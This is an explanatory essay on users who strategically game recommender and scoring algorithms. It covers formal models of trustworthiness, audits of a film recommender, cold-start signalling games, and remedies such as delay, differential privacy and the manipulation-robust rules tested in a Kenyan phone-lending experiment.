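The model starts from a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. A recommender can't learn every entry, so it uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split the table into patterns and give each one a strength. It keeps only the patterns stronger than a limit $\alpha$, which is lower for systems that can explore more. It then recommends to each user the item with her highest rating in the table rebuilt from those patterns.

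Suppose a majority and a minority of users like entirely different items, and $\alpha$ lies between the strength of the minority's strongest pattern and the strength of the majority's weakest pattern. Then, by Theorem 3.1, every majority user gets her favourite item, and every minority user gets a popular item that she doesn't like.

Now $c$ members of the majority give a niche item a rating of $\eta$, although they have no interest in it. Only some minority users like the item, and they like nothing else. Under Corollary 3.1, the group improves total welfare if $\eta$ is lower than every majority user's rating of her own favourite and

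$$\alpha^2<\min\{\sigma^2,\;\eta^2c+R\}-\eta\sqrt{n}\,A$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the majority's weakest pattern, $R$ is the sum of the squared genuine ratings of the niche item, and $n$ is the number of popular items. $A$ is the largest total rating that the group's members give to any one popular item. The group has to be large enough to lift the niche item above the limit. Its members' tastes also have to be varied, which keeps $A$ small. Otherwise the recommender will not distinguish liking the niche item from liking whatever they all like.

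For instance, suppose 2,500 majority users are spread evenly over 25 popular items, and each rates her favourite 1 and everything else 0. Another 36 users like only the niche item and rate it 1. Each majority pattern has strength $\sqrt{100}=10$ and the minority's has strength $\sqrt{36}=6$, so a recommender with $\alpha=8$ discards the minority's taste. Now suppose 200 majority users, eight from the fans of each popular item, rate the niche item 0.5. The right-hand side is then 86 − 20 = 66, which is more than $\alpha^2=64$, so all 36 minority users get the item they like. Nobody else's recommendation changes.

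The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this example it guarantees success for evenly spread groups of 200 to 350, but a direct calculation shows that 100 people would be enough.

The platform also benefits. It has 36 more satisfied users, which is a gain if it cares about how well its recommendations suit people. If it earns from engagement, which the paper measures as the sum of all ratings, a protest against the algorithm can raise its revenue, because the group's insincere ratings count too. They add 100 to that sum in the example.

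The paper tests the idea on data from the book site Goodreads, with a small language model trained to recommend young-adult books. Before any collective action, the model recommended the books of ten little-known authors to between 7 and 58 percent of the test readers who had shelved them. In the simulation, 80 percent of the readers of popular books then added one of these books to their shelves and interacted with the authors' earlier work. After retraining, the model recommended the books to between 90 and 100 percent of those test readers, and its overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 percent. A real campaign would be unlikely to recruit even a small fraction of that 80 percent. Each author also had only 10 to 26 test readers, and the gains don't show how often the retrained model would recommend these books to people who don't want them.

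In May 2025, the researchers surveyed 100 Americans through Prolific, an online service for recruiting study participants, and 32 said they had tried to influence other people's feeds. Twenty had engaged with something for that purpose and 20 had avoided engaging with something, so eight had done both. Of the 20 who had engaged, 16 wanted to promote people or sources they liked or supported. Of the 20 who had avoided engaging, eight wanted to stop the spread of content they thought harmful and seven mentioned politics. The paper presents the survey as a preliminary look at the scale of the behaviour, not as a statistical estimate.

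### What the gains cost later

All these benefits depend on the algorithm staying as it is. In the niche item example, the ratings add up to 136, while the genuine ones add up to 36. A platform that used the total to decide how much of this content to commission would overestimate demand almost fourfold. If the platform later explored more and lowered $\alpha$ to 5, the 36 fans would get their item without help, and the group's ratings would only add errors to the data.

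The case against steering is that it improves the result under the present algorithm but produces data that mislead the platform about how the next one would perform. How favourable this trade-off is depends on the size of the gain and the harm, and in the film recommender it is more favourable than it first appears. Cen and colleagues note that their guarantee that this platform never earns less from a strategic user than from a naive one holds for any algorithm and hypothesis class. Misleading data can therefore hurt the platform only by leading it to choose the wrong algorithm.

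The toxicity filter was such a case. The platform misled by its strategic user would reject the filter and stay at 0.78 clicks per recommendation. A platform with a naive user would adopt it and go from 0.75 to 0.77, so the platform with the strategic user would still be slightly ahead despite its mistake.

That lead is only about 0.01, though, and the platform makes more than one decision. If the misled platform also rejected a second improvement of the same size, the platform with the naive user would be ahead, at about 0.79 to 0.78. The misled platform also gives up far more than it realises, because its strategic user would have brought it 0.95 under the filter. Strategic behaviour becomes worse for a platform the more often it chooses between algorithms based on its logs.

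A platform whose payoff isn't aligned with its users' faces no tradeoff in deciding whether to discourage strategic behaviour. The video service paid by the view immediately loses 14 percent of its views because of the cat viewer's steering, and it also gets misleading data.

Platforms can also learn in other ways what they learn from steering. Luo traced how a recommender picked up hidden demand from a temporary campaign, and suggests that platforms could design such interventions deliberately to discover tastes the algorithm has missed. Luo also argues for judging these interventions by their long-run effects on the whole system. The same advice applies to steering, because it improves clicks right away but does its harm later, in decisions that nobody may trace back to the data.

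### Which platforms should mind

According to Cen and colleagues, a platform may have little incentive to earn its users' trust if it benefits greatly from their strategic behaviour, relies little on their data for prediction, or runs little risk of losing them. Platforms have the most reason to discourage strategic behaviour if they redesign often, reuse their data and have users who can easily go elsewhere.

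The case for discouraging strategic behaviour is clearest for a large video feed that compares new ranking algorithms every week, especially if it screens them on old logs before trying any on real viewers. It is just as clear for a music service that uses one listener's history to choose songs for others, since each new use of that history inherits the same errors. The case probably extends to hiring tools. An employer who has to interview unwanted candidates to keep the tool from narrowing its suggestions is doing work that he pays the tool to do, and he can switch to another tool when the contract ends.

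By contrast, a small subscription service can allow strategic behaviour if it has a stable catalogue, uses viewing data only to arrange its menu, and has no plans to change how it does so. It earns the same fee whatever people watch and keeps subscribers by showing them things they like, so it can let them skip films to improve their suggestions.

Drivers who depend on one app for their income can't easily leave it, so the company loses little by ignoring why they game it, even though they are the users who most need a defence. Outside observers therefore can't infer from the company's indifference to gaming that its users are content.

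A platform that wants to discourage steering has to be careful about how it does so. It could make steering harder, for example by concealing which signals count or by ignoring sudden changes in behaviour. In the cat example, if steering took too much effort, the viewer would give up and watch everything. The platform would then have a record of her viewing without steering, but her payoff would fall from 0.73 to 0.60. She would still want fewer cats, and the easiest remaining way to see fewer would be to open another app.

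## Setting a design target and finding why users game the system

A platform can be strategy-proof, meaning that no user can gain by departing from naive behaviour, and still be useless. Cen and colleagues imagine a video service that recommends only videos no user enjoys. Clicking on one leaves a viewer worse off, so the naive response is to ignore them all, and no other response would do better. The service would collect only sincere responses, but neither it nor its users would benefit.

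Milder designs have the same defect. If the film service from the forecasting example stops learning and shows all 20 films equally often, clicks no longer affect later recommendations, so users have no reason to withhold them. But the user who likes eight A films and seven B films drops from 0.78 liked films per recommendation to 0.75, and the one who likes five A films and one B film drops from 0.49 to 0.30.

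Some people have tried a feed of this sort. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports interviews with 34 people who used recommendation apps, nearly all Chinese ones such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu. Three had switched off personalisation on Xiaohongshu because they worried about privacy or addiction. They eventually switched it back on because the plain feed was much less relevant.

### Two conditions

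Cen and colleagues ask for more than strategy-proofness. As before, $q^*$ is the strategic user's strategy and $q^{BR}$ is the naive one. A platform is trustworthy at level $\kappa$ if it meets a no-gain condition,

$$\min_{\mu\in\Delta(S(q^*))}\bar U(\mu,q^*)\;\le\;\min_{\mu\in\Delta(S(q^{BR}))}\bar U(\mu,q^{BR}),$$

and a payoff floor,

$$\min_{\mu\in\Delta(S(q^{BR}))}\bar U(\mu,q^{BR})\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

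Each minimum is the user's average payoff, after subtracting effort, under the worst belief the platform might settle on. The no-gain condition requires that a strategic user do no better than a naive one. She can't do worse either, because $q^*$ is her best strategy, so the two sides are equal whenever the condition holds. The payoff floor requires that naive behaviour give her at least $\kappa$. A service that gives its users −1 whatever they do meets the no-gain condition, but it is not trustworthy at any level above −1.

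Both conditions have counterparts in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants. The no-gain condition resembles incentive compatibility, which means people do best by reporting their true preferences. The payoff floor resembles individual rationality, which means no one is worse off taking part than staying out.

The definition does not say how high $\kappa$ should be. Individual rationality would set it at whatever the user could get elsewhere, which is a weak test for people with nowhere else to go, such as drivers who depend on one app. Cen and colleagues want a more demanding $\kappa$, which they describe as the payoff below which a user stops trusting the platform, even if she keeps using it. The simplest way to compare two designs is to work out the highest $\kappa$ each one reaches, which is the naive user's payoff.

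The no-gain condition also has a loophole. Because $\bar U$ counts effort, a platform can meet the condition just by making steering take more effort, and would then be trustworthy for the film user at 0.75. Cen and colleagues would rather reduce what users gain from steering, but either method meets the condition, and only the level of $\kappa$ distinguishes them.

### Whose idea of trust?

Cen and colleagues liken their definition to what the political theorist Russell Hardin calls trust as encapsulated interest (*Internet Capital*, 2004). For Hardin, I trust you if we have a continuing relationship and I am confident that you value it enough to take my interests into account as part of your own.

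Both accounts hold that the two sides need not want the same things, so a video service can pursue advertising revenue and still deserve trust. Trust also depends on who the parties are, so a platform can be trustworthy for one user and not for another. And it requires the parties to expect to keep dealing with each other. For the same reason, people steer a feed only if they expect more recommendations from it.

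But Hardin's account depends on the other side's reasons for behaving well, while the definition covers only what the user gets from one fixed algorithm and hypothesis class. Suppose a user likes eight A films and no B films. "Likes A" describes her quite well, so she gets 0.78 by behaving naively and can't improve on it. The film service may still have no interest in keeping her. Its next redesign could ruin her feed, and the definition would give no warning beforehand.

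Hardin also thinks it pointless to speak of trust where there is almost no risk of being let down. The user in the game knows the algorithm completely and can calculate her payoff in advance, so she has little need for trust. Farrell's *Trust, Distrust, and Power* discusses a similar objection to Hardin by Laurence Becker, who argues that trust based on expectations of this kind is really just knowledge and power. Farrell thinks Becker oversimplifies, but the objection is a good one against a model with a fully informed user.

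Cen and colleagues deliberately leave out the platform's perceived qualities, such as its credibility and reputation. They say this brings them closer to Hardin, but leaving out reputation takes them further from him. For Hardin, a shop protects its reputation because it wants customers to come back, so its reputation is evidence that it has an interest in treating them well. Users who can't inspect a platform's algorithm have few other clues about whether the platform has that interest.

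Leaving out perception also has a practical drawback. Even if a platform met both conditions, people who misunderstand it might still game it, such as Uber drivers with mistaken theories about how the app offers trips.

Privacy is also missing. Cen and colleagues mention that a platform's willingness to protect it affects trustworthiness, but nothing in their formulas represents it. If the embarrassment of a recorded view counts as part of the user's payoff from a video, a viewer who avoids that video is behaving naively, and the platform passes the no-gain condition even though she avoids the video because of its record-keeping. Hardin, writing before learned feeds were common, named violation of privacy as the biggest risk in many online dealings. His definition of trust in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which the records-research project InterPARES Trust quotes, covers only "the relevant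 matter", so a listener could trust a music service with her taste but not with her data.

### An audit of the film recommender

Even with these gaps, the definition is precise enough to use as a test. An auditor picks a user with known tastes, works out her payoff from behaving naively, and looks for a strategy with a higher payoff.

The user who likes eight A films and seven B films gains 0.03 by clicking only on the A films she likes. To do this, she has to ignore the seven B films she likes. Each has a 0.0025 chance of filling any given slot, so she withholds a click on 0.0175 of her recommendations, and this effort reduces her gain by 0.0175λ. She therefore games the system unless λ is greater than 0.03/0.0175, or about 1.7.

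In this example, a film she enjoys is worth 1. The effort of ignoring one would have to equal a loss of 1.7 to deter her, on top of the enjoyment she gives up. Scrolling past a film takes almost no effort, so the platform fails to deter her.

The auditor can reach this verdict without knowing λ by judging whether the threshold is implausibly high. The cat viewer gains 0.13 by watching just under 64 percent of her cat clips, which departs from naive behaviour on about 14 percent of her feed. Her threshold is therefore lower, and λ would have to exceed roughly 0.9.

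The film user's effort is so small because her steering has worked. Once the platform has inferred that she likes A, it rarely shows her the B films she has to ignore. She skipped most of them early on, before it had made that inference. The game counts only long-run payoffs, so it leaves out this early period, but an audit should include it for someone who visits a few times a year.

The same recommender gives very different results for other tastes:

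| Films she likes | Naive payoff | Best payoff from gaming, before effort | λ needed to deter her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in A, 7 in B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.7 |
| 5 in A, 1 in B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 75 |
| 7 in A, 7 in B | 0.70 | 0.68 | none |
| 1 in A, none in B | 0.10 | lower than 0.10 | none |

The user in the last row has no reason to game the system, but she enjoys fewer than one recommendation in ten. A platform that counted only how many of its users strategize would count her as a success, so the target has to cover both conditions. Because the target depends on the user, it makes sense to report the share of users who meet it at a stated $\kappa$.

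Suppose the platform adds a user model that predicts clicks on exactly the 15 films the first user likes. If she clicks on all of them, the platform settles on that model and she gets 0.05 × 15/20 + 0.95 × 1, or about 0.99. Gaming can't raise this, because every personalised slot already holds a film she likes and her clicks don't affect the random ones. The platform is trustworthy for her at 0.99 no matter how little effort steering takes.

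On a real platform, the auditor would have to ask people about their tastes or run test accounts with invented ones. No one can try every possible strategy, so finding that none of 50 test accounts gained by pretending is encouraging but doesn't prove that the no-gain condition holds.

### Three reasons to game

An audit shows that a user gains from gaming the algorithm, but not why. Cen and colleagues name three causes, each of which leaves different evidence: misspecified user models, a changing state that the platform can't observe, and an algorithm that works against the user.

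Misspecification gives users a reason to pose as a type the platform recognises, and they typically complain of being pigeonholed. In the 2024 survey by Cen and colleagues, one respondent clicks "like" on YouTube videos he dislikes, clicks "dislike" on ones he likes, and sometimes leaves the room with a video playing, to be "purposefully unpredictable". He then goes to his subscriptions for what he wants to see.

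A platform can look for that contradiction between what he chooses for himself and what he does in the feed. It isn't conclusive evidence, since people also use deliberate choices to steer the algorithm. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, 19 of the 34 interviewees said they start searches partly to tell the algorithm what they want. Another sign is a user who likes some posts in a category and rejects others. One interviewee enjoyed fashion posts in general but had particular tastes within fashion, and a model with a single number for fashion can't represent those preferences.

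The unseen state may be a mood or an occasion. For example, somebody may shop for everyday clothes most of the year and for a wedding outfit in May. Cen and colleagues model this by starting each round of the game with a random draw of a state $x_t$, which the user knows and the platform doesn't. Her behaviour and payoff then depend on $x_t$ as well as on the item.

The film service shows how this differs from misspecification. Suppose a user wants A films on half her visits and B films on the other half, and enjoys all ten films in whichever class suits her mood. If she clicks on what she likes, the platform concludes that she likes everything, and half of what it shows her doesn't match her mood, so she gets 0.50. A model with a click rate of one half for every film would describe her average behaviour exactly but produce the same feed. If she instead uses a separate account for each mood,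 she gets 0.05 × 10/20 + 0.95 × 1 on both, or about 0.98.

If such a user uses one account for both moods, her clicks change between visits but hardly at all within a visit. If she has already split her visits between two accounts, each account looks unusually consistent, and the platform may never connect them. She could also keep one account and visit only when she wants A films. The platform then loses half her visits, and its log shows no sign of her other mood.

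Private browsing, which also came up in the 2024 survey, can keep a passing interest out of a user's profile. Sometimes the hidden state is who is using the phone. One respondent tries to limit what a friend with different musical tastes searches for on her device, and another opens friends' links from a separate account. Such complaints are about "ruining" or "poisoning" an algorithm that otherwise works well enough. But private browsing can also be about privacy, as with a respondent who looks up embarrassing things in private mode to avoid the advertisements that would follow.

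The last cause is what the algorithm does with its knowledge of the user, and it remains even if the platform models her perfectly and knows her mood. Cen and colleagues mention feeds that show far too much of something after one click on it. Uber's rule of five acceptances in ten requests is another example, because it would have rewarded drivers for taking bad trips however well Uber modeled them.

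*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how often a user must refuse tempting content that is worth less to her before an engagement-maximising algorithm does better by offering something else. Suppose a favourite singer's songs keep her listening for 30 minutes, while calm music, which is worth more to her, keeps her listening for 12. The algorithm gets more listening time by offering the singer unless she turns the singer down more than 60 percent of the time. Only a user who looks far enough ahead will find it worthwhile to refuse that often. The others go along with the algorithm, so a lack of gaming does not show that a feed serves its users.

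In such cases users complain about quantity or wasted time, and this shows up as users refusing things they would enjoy, or leaving. Twelve of the 34 interviewees had stopped using an app or switched to another to signal their displeasure. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults on social media, gives evidence that engagement and users' wishes diverge. Feeds built on what participants said they wanted differed from the engagement-maximising feed more than a random feed did, and the engagement feed's top posts were less trustworthy. Stated wishes aren't a perfect standard, because people may describe the news reader they would like to be. The comparison also doesn't show that anyone games a feed because of this gap.

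In Hardin's terms, the first two causes are failures of competence, and only the third is a conflict of interest. Hardin thought competence was all that mattered in dealings with shops, online or off. A user can't easily tell incompetence from a conflict of interest, since a feed full of the wrong films looks the same whether the platform misunderstands her or ignores her.

An auditor can separate the causes by repeating the calculation, removing one obstacle at a time. The auditor first gives the platform an exact model of the user's naive behaviour, then also gives it information about her mood.

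| User | Naive payoff now | Best payoff from gaming, before effort | Naive payoff with an exact model | Naive payoff if the platform also sees her mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes 15 of the 20 films | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Likes A and B films in turn | 0.50 | 0.98 (two accounts) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Cat viewer | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Even if a platform's model exactly predicts that the cat viewer watches everything, an algorithm that gives the keenest cat watchers the most cat videos would still fill 80 percent of her feed with them. Her reason to game the system therefore comes from the algorithm.

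Real cases combine these causes. The listener who likes calm music at work may want the singer in the evening, so whether she is at work is a hidden state. But a service paid by listening time would play the singer at work even if it knew she was working. Nobody knows which cause is most common, and Cen and colleagues say in the 2024 study that evidence is lacking. In the interviews, people who used ordinary actions such as clicking and swiping to shape their feeds mainly wanted more variety and more relevant posts, but any of the three causes could produce either wish.

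The list also omits people who game the system on someone else's behalf. The majority users in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* had nothing to gain personally from their false ratings, so an audit of their payoffs would find no problem even though 200 of the platform's users were misreporting their tastes.

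## Changing the algorithm so that gaming does not pay

A platform that finds its users gaining from false signals can change how its algorithm learns so that they gain less. Computer scientists and economists have proposed several ways to do this, most of which exist only in theory. Some apply to one person's feed, and others only to models trained on many people's data.

### A signalling game for new users

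Haupt and colleagues study new users, about whom a platform knows least. Their model is a signalling game, in which one side knows something and the other has to infer it from her behaviour. It has three stages:

1. The platform commits to a rule that turns a record of views into a choice of content.
2. The platform shows the user a mix of items, and she decides how often to watch each kind. Researchers call this stage the cold start.
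3. The platform applies its rule to her record and serves her the chosen kind of content from then on.

The user gains 1 by watching an item she likes, loses 1 by watching one she dislikes, and gets 0 from skipping. She can't control her record exactly, because the number of views varies by chance around an average she chooses. The platform's payoff is the same as hers, but she may still game the system because her record is short and the platform may misread it.

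In their main example, majority users like everything made for them, 90 percent of mainstream items and nothing made for the minority. Minority users like 90 percent of both mainstream items and items made for them, and nothing made for the majority. The cold start shows each user one item on average, equally likely to be of any of the three kinds, and the later stage counts twice as much. After the cold start, the platform serves minority content to anyone who has watched a minority item or nothing at all, and majority content to everyone else.

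A minority user who watches what she likes has a 19 percent chance of being recorded as watching mainstream items but no minority ones. The platform then classifies her as a majority user and shows her only things she dislikes. Her payoff is 0.60 from the cold start and 1.45 from the later stage, or 2.05 in total. If she skips all mainstream items, her cold-start payoff falls to 0.30, but the platform always classifies her correctly, so her later payoff rises to 1.80 and her total to 2.10. She therefore does better by hiding a taste she shares with the majority, and she hides it.

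If an empty record led to majority content instead, she would do slightly better by watching minority items she dislikes, to make sure her record includes at least one. Haupt and colleagues describe an equilibrium with both distortions, but with their numbers, each helps her under only one of the two rules for empty records. One TikTok user they surveyed does both, watching videos from the right category to the end and skipping those from the "wrong" ones.

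In general, they prove that if the platform serves at least two kinds of content and no user is sure to like or dislike any kind, some users will not behave naively if they care enough about the future. When there are only two types of user, each member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the others in her group behaved naively. When the others exaggerate, the platform learns an exaggerated picture of the group's tastes, so a member who watches what she likes looks less like part of the group.

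### Three remedies for the cold start

Haupt and colleagues propose that the platform rely on a prior, its own estimate of how tastes are distributed before it sees anyone's record. If that estimate is correct and the platform expects gaming, it can choose the rule that works best under gaming. It can't do worse than a platform that takes views at face value, because it could always adopt the same rule. In the example, it would know that everyone likes 90 percent of mainstream items and could recommend those to everybody, so nobody would have a reason to hide anything.

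Few platforms have such knowledge, because most of their data come from people who may be trying to steer the algorithm. A platform can use a cruder version, treating the group as larger than it looks by adding copies of its members' data before training. If there are two groups and one distorts its viewing, treating that group as larger can raise its payoff in either stage. The other group may be worse off, because the platform will misclassify more of its members.

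The platform can also announce that it will ignore views of some items, as if it switched on a private mode whenever they appeared. Mainstream items are the natural choice, because both groups like them equally and a view says nothing about who is watching. Minority users can then watch them freely. Haupt and colleagues note that this gain in the cold start comes with a loss in the later stage. With the numbers of their example, that loss can be large or nil, depending on what the platform does with an empty record:

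| What the platform does | Minority user's payoff | Majority user's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes views at face value | 2.10 | 1.57 |
| Ignores mainstream views, treats an empty record as majority | 1.08 | 2.63 |
| Ignores mainstream views, serves mainstream items after an empty record | 2.40 | 2.49 |
| Serves mainstream items to everyone after the cold start | 2.40 | 2.43 |
| Serves mainstream items to everyone from the beginning | 2.70 | 2.70 |

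So a promise to ignore data can hurt the people it is meant to help, unless the platform also has something safe to show those it can't classify. Taking options away from a player can create new equilibria, because an outcome the player would have abandoned can become stable once the better option is gone. Haupt and colleagues assume the opposite when they argue that such promises never lead to worse equilibria. But a platform that can make the promise can also decline to, so having the choice does no harm.

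The last proposal is to change the opening items. Replacing an item with one that every type of user likes at least as much makes the cold start more enjoyable, and using items on which the groups differ more sharply lets the platform classify naive users more accurately. These two aims usually conflict. Here, mainstream items please everyone but don't help the platform tell the groups apart, while each group's own items help a lot but annoy the other group.

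The last row of the table does best only because the example makes mainstream items nearly as good as anyone's favourites. If people liked only a third of the mainstream items, a feed made up entirely of them would serve everybody badly, and the platform would have to learn each user's tastes. The model also assumes that users know the rule exactly and that the platform stops learning after the cold start. Haupt and colleagues did not test the remedies on users.

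### Waiting before using the data

A platform can also discourage gaming by delaying its reward. Suppose a user values enjoyment 10 percent less for each day she has to wait for it. Sending a false signal lowers her enjoyment by 0.1 now and raises it by 1 when the platform acts on the signal. She sends it if the platform waits 21 days, when the gain is worth 0.109 to her today, but not if the platform waits 22 days, when the gain is worth 0.098.

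That calculation assumes a single gain, but a better feed brings a gain every day. At this discount rate, a gain of 1 on every day after the delay is worth ten times as much as a single gain of 1. With daily gains, the platform has to wait 44 days.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) gives the general bound. Suppose a learner ignores each response for $D$ rounds, and the user discounts by a factor $\gamma$ per round and can get between 0 and 1 in each. Then she never picks a response that is worse for her at the moment than the best one by more than

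$$\varepsilon=\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof compares her plan with one that differs only in a single round, where she gives the best immediate response. The learner behaves identically under both plans for the next $D-1$ rounds. After that, switching can reduce her payoff by at most 1 per round, a discounted total of at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$. If her plan gave up more than that in the current round, she would gain by switching. The learner therefore receives nearly naive responses after a delay, and needs a learning method that tolerates errors of size $\varepsilon$.

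*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who repeatedly offers goods to the same buyer and sets prices based on what the buyer accepts. The buyer has a reason to refuse fair prices early on to bring later ones down. If the buyer discounts the future, the seller can use an algorithm whose average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but if the buyer doesn't, every pricing algorithm loses a fixed share of revenue, however long the relationship lasts.

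This result is also the main objection to using delay on a feed. The user in Cen and colleagues' game cares only about where her feed ends up, so waiting does not deter her. Real users are probably less patient, but the necessary delay grows quickly with their patience. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, deterring the one-off gain takes a delay of 230 days, and deterring the recurring gain takes 688.

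Delaying when an algorithm learns from users' choices discourages gaming by people who will leave soon. An employer with one vacancy gains nothing by gaming a hiring tool that starts learning from his choices only after he has hired somebody. But he also gets no benefit from honest signals, just as a shopper looking for a wedding outfit in May would not see any until June. The platform has to tell users about the delay, because those who expect a quick reward will keep sending false signals.

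### Limiting how much one person's data can matter

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a result. Its inventors wanted to stop outsiders from learning what a database holds about an individual. McSherry and Talwar (2007) pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that it also limits what anyone can gain by lying about their data.

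Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that trains a model on data, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every possible result $o$,

$$\Pr[M(D')=o]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)=o]$$

Suppose $D$ contains her honest data and $D'$ her false data, and let $u(o)\ge 0$ be her payoff from result $o$. Multiplying both sides by $u(o)$ and adding up over all results gives

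$$\mathbb E\big[u(M(D'))\big]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E\big[u(M(D))\big]$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.051, so lying can raise a user's expected payoff by at most about 5.1 percent. This limit holds whatever she wants, whatever she knows about the algorithm and however patient she is. The platform doesn't have to know anything about her tastes or how hard it is to fake a signal.

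A 5 percent cap on the gain from gaming can still leave users a reason to game. The film user who likes 15 of the 20 films gains 4 percent by hiding her taste for B films, which is within the cap. Differential privacy also limits what a user can lose by lying to about 5 percent, so it gives nobody a strong reason to be honest either. This may not matter much on a feed, because watching what one likes is more enjoyable.

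The limit has to cover everything a person does. If a platform protects each click separately with an epsilon of 0.05, someone who fakes 20 clicks faces a limit of $e^{1}$, or 2.7 times their honest payoff, which is too high to deter gaming. Coordination weakens the limit in the same way. With an epsilon of 0.05 per person, a group of 20 also faces a limit of 2.7, and the 200 people who promote a niche item in the example based on *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* face no meaningful limit. The epsilons can also add up over time if each week's model builds on the last.

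The protection comes from random noise, which hurts small groups most. When each person adds at most one to a count, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2/\varepsilon$, or about 28 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. That makes almost no difference to a song with 100,000 fans, but it can obscure the 36 fans of the niche item. If each person's record affects 100 such counts, the noise on each count has to be 100 times larger.

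A feed built from one person's own data can't use this method, because such a feed is meant to change when her behaviour does. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ applied to each recommendation in the cat example, a viewer recorded as a fan could see at most 42 percent cat clips instead of 80, because an occasional viewer sees 40. The method therefore suits the parts of a recommender that learn from everybody's data, such as a model of which songs go together.

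### Rules that allow for the cost of faking

Some signals are easier to fake than others, and a platform that knows how much easier can account for faking when it chooses its rule. The best evidence for this approach comes from a field experiment in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). The experiment was designed to imitate phone-based lending, in which lenders set credit limits based on how people use their phones and borrowers learn what raises those limits. The paper cites a press report of a fraudster who tested one lender's system with 30 SIM cards, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

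In their model, the decision is a linear score, $\alpha+\beta x$, where $x$ is a behaviour such as the number of texts sent. Everyone wants a high score. Someone whose natural behaviour is $x_0$ can shift it at a cost of $\tfrac12c(x-x_0)^2$, and does best by choosing

$$x^*=x_0+\frac{\beta}{c}$$

The more the rule rewards a behaviour and the easier it is to fake, the more people fake it. The platform usually picks the weights that predict best on data from people who had no reason to fake their behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues instead pick the weights that predict best once everyone's behaviour has shifted to $x^*$.

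If faking were equally hard for everyone, each person's score would rise by $\beta^2/c$, and a platform could cancel this error by subtracting the same amount from every score. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows that the error is proportional to the penalty on large weights in ridge regression, a standard prediction method. Differences in people's ability to fake are harder to correct for, because a high score may then belong to a suitable person or to a skilled faker. Björkegren and colleagues' method therefore gives less weight to signals that some people fake much more than others.

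The industry's usual response to gaming is to retrain the rule on recent data. In one simulation, an ordinary rule has a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people respond to it. Retraining makes the rule alternate between two sets of weights, and after a thousand rounds its error in use is still over 1,000. The robust rule has an error of 7.3 on the original data and 6.9 in use.

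### The Kenyan experiment

The researchers built an app that records how people use their phones, and 1,557 Kenyan smartphone owners took part. Financial regulations prevented real lending, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them. The experiment had several kinds of week:

- **Control weeks** paid people whatever they did, which revealed their natural behaviour.
- **Simple weeks** paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. These measured how easily people could change each behaviour.
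- **Complex weeks** paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the person was, say, a high earner. The researchers randomised whether the app used an ordinary rule or a robust one, and whether people could see the rule.

People who could see the rule received a formula and a calculator. Under one formula, they earned 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts they sent and another 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls they made.

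In the simple weeks, some signals were much harder to change than others. Sending ten more texts than usual in a week costs a typical person an estimated 2 cents in effort and money, while making ten more calls costs about 24 cents. Incoming calls are harder to change than outgoing ones. Faking is about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability as for someone at the 10th.

The ordinary rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent, because high earners sent fewer texts. Given the estimated cost of changing behavior, that would lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, which would lead them to send three fewer. It also stopped counting incoming texts and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

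Across all the predictions, the typical error in payments (the root mean square, in dollars) was as follows:

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| People could not see the rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| People could see the rule | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3 percent increase for disclosing the robust rule, measured against the error of the secret ordinary rule. Compared with the robust rule's own secret version, the increase is about 11 percent. An earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put the increase from disclosure at about 8 percent.

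Secrecy worked fairly well in the short run. When people couldn't see the rule, 38.5 percent of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when they could. But each person faced a given rule for only a week, whereas a lender's customers have months to work it out.

Phone use also explained only about 3 percent of the differences in income in this sample, so even the best rule paid most people similar amounts. The robust rule clearly beat the ordinary one when the researchers pooled all the predictions, but for income alone the difference could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that a platform can measure how hard it is to fake behavior and use this to reduce errors, but it doesn't show how well the method works when signals are strong and the stakes are high.

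Measuring what it costs users to change their behaviour is expensive, since the platform has to offer people randomly assigned payments to change it. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) tests a cheaper method, which is to ask people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. Their answers implied that changing calls costs 1.4 times as much as changing texts, whereas the experiment found a ratio of about 14. Even so, the paper's model predicts that a rule based on the survey would achieve about four fifths of the improvement for income, though none for intelligence.

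The method needs adapting before it can help a video feed. A lender can eventually check who repaid, and the researchers knew each participant's income from a survey. A feed has no comparable record of people's tastes unless it learns them in some other way. Borrowers also all want the same thing, while one viewer may fake an interest in cats and another may hide it. The experiment with simple payments does carry over, and a platform could use it to find out which of its signals people can fake easily.

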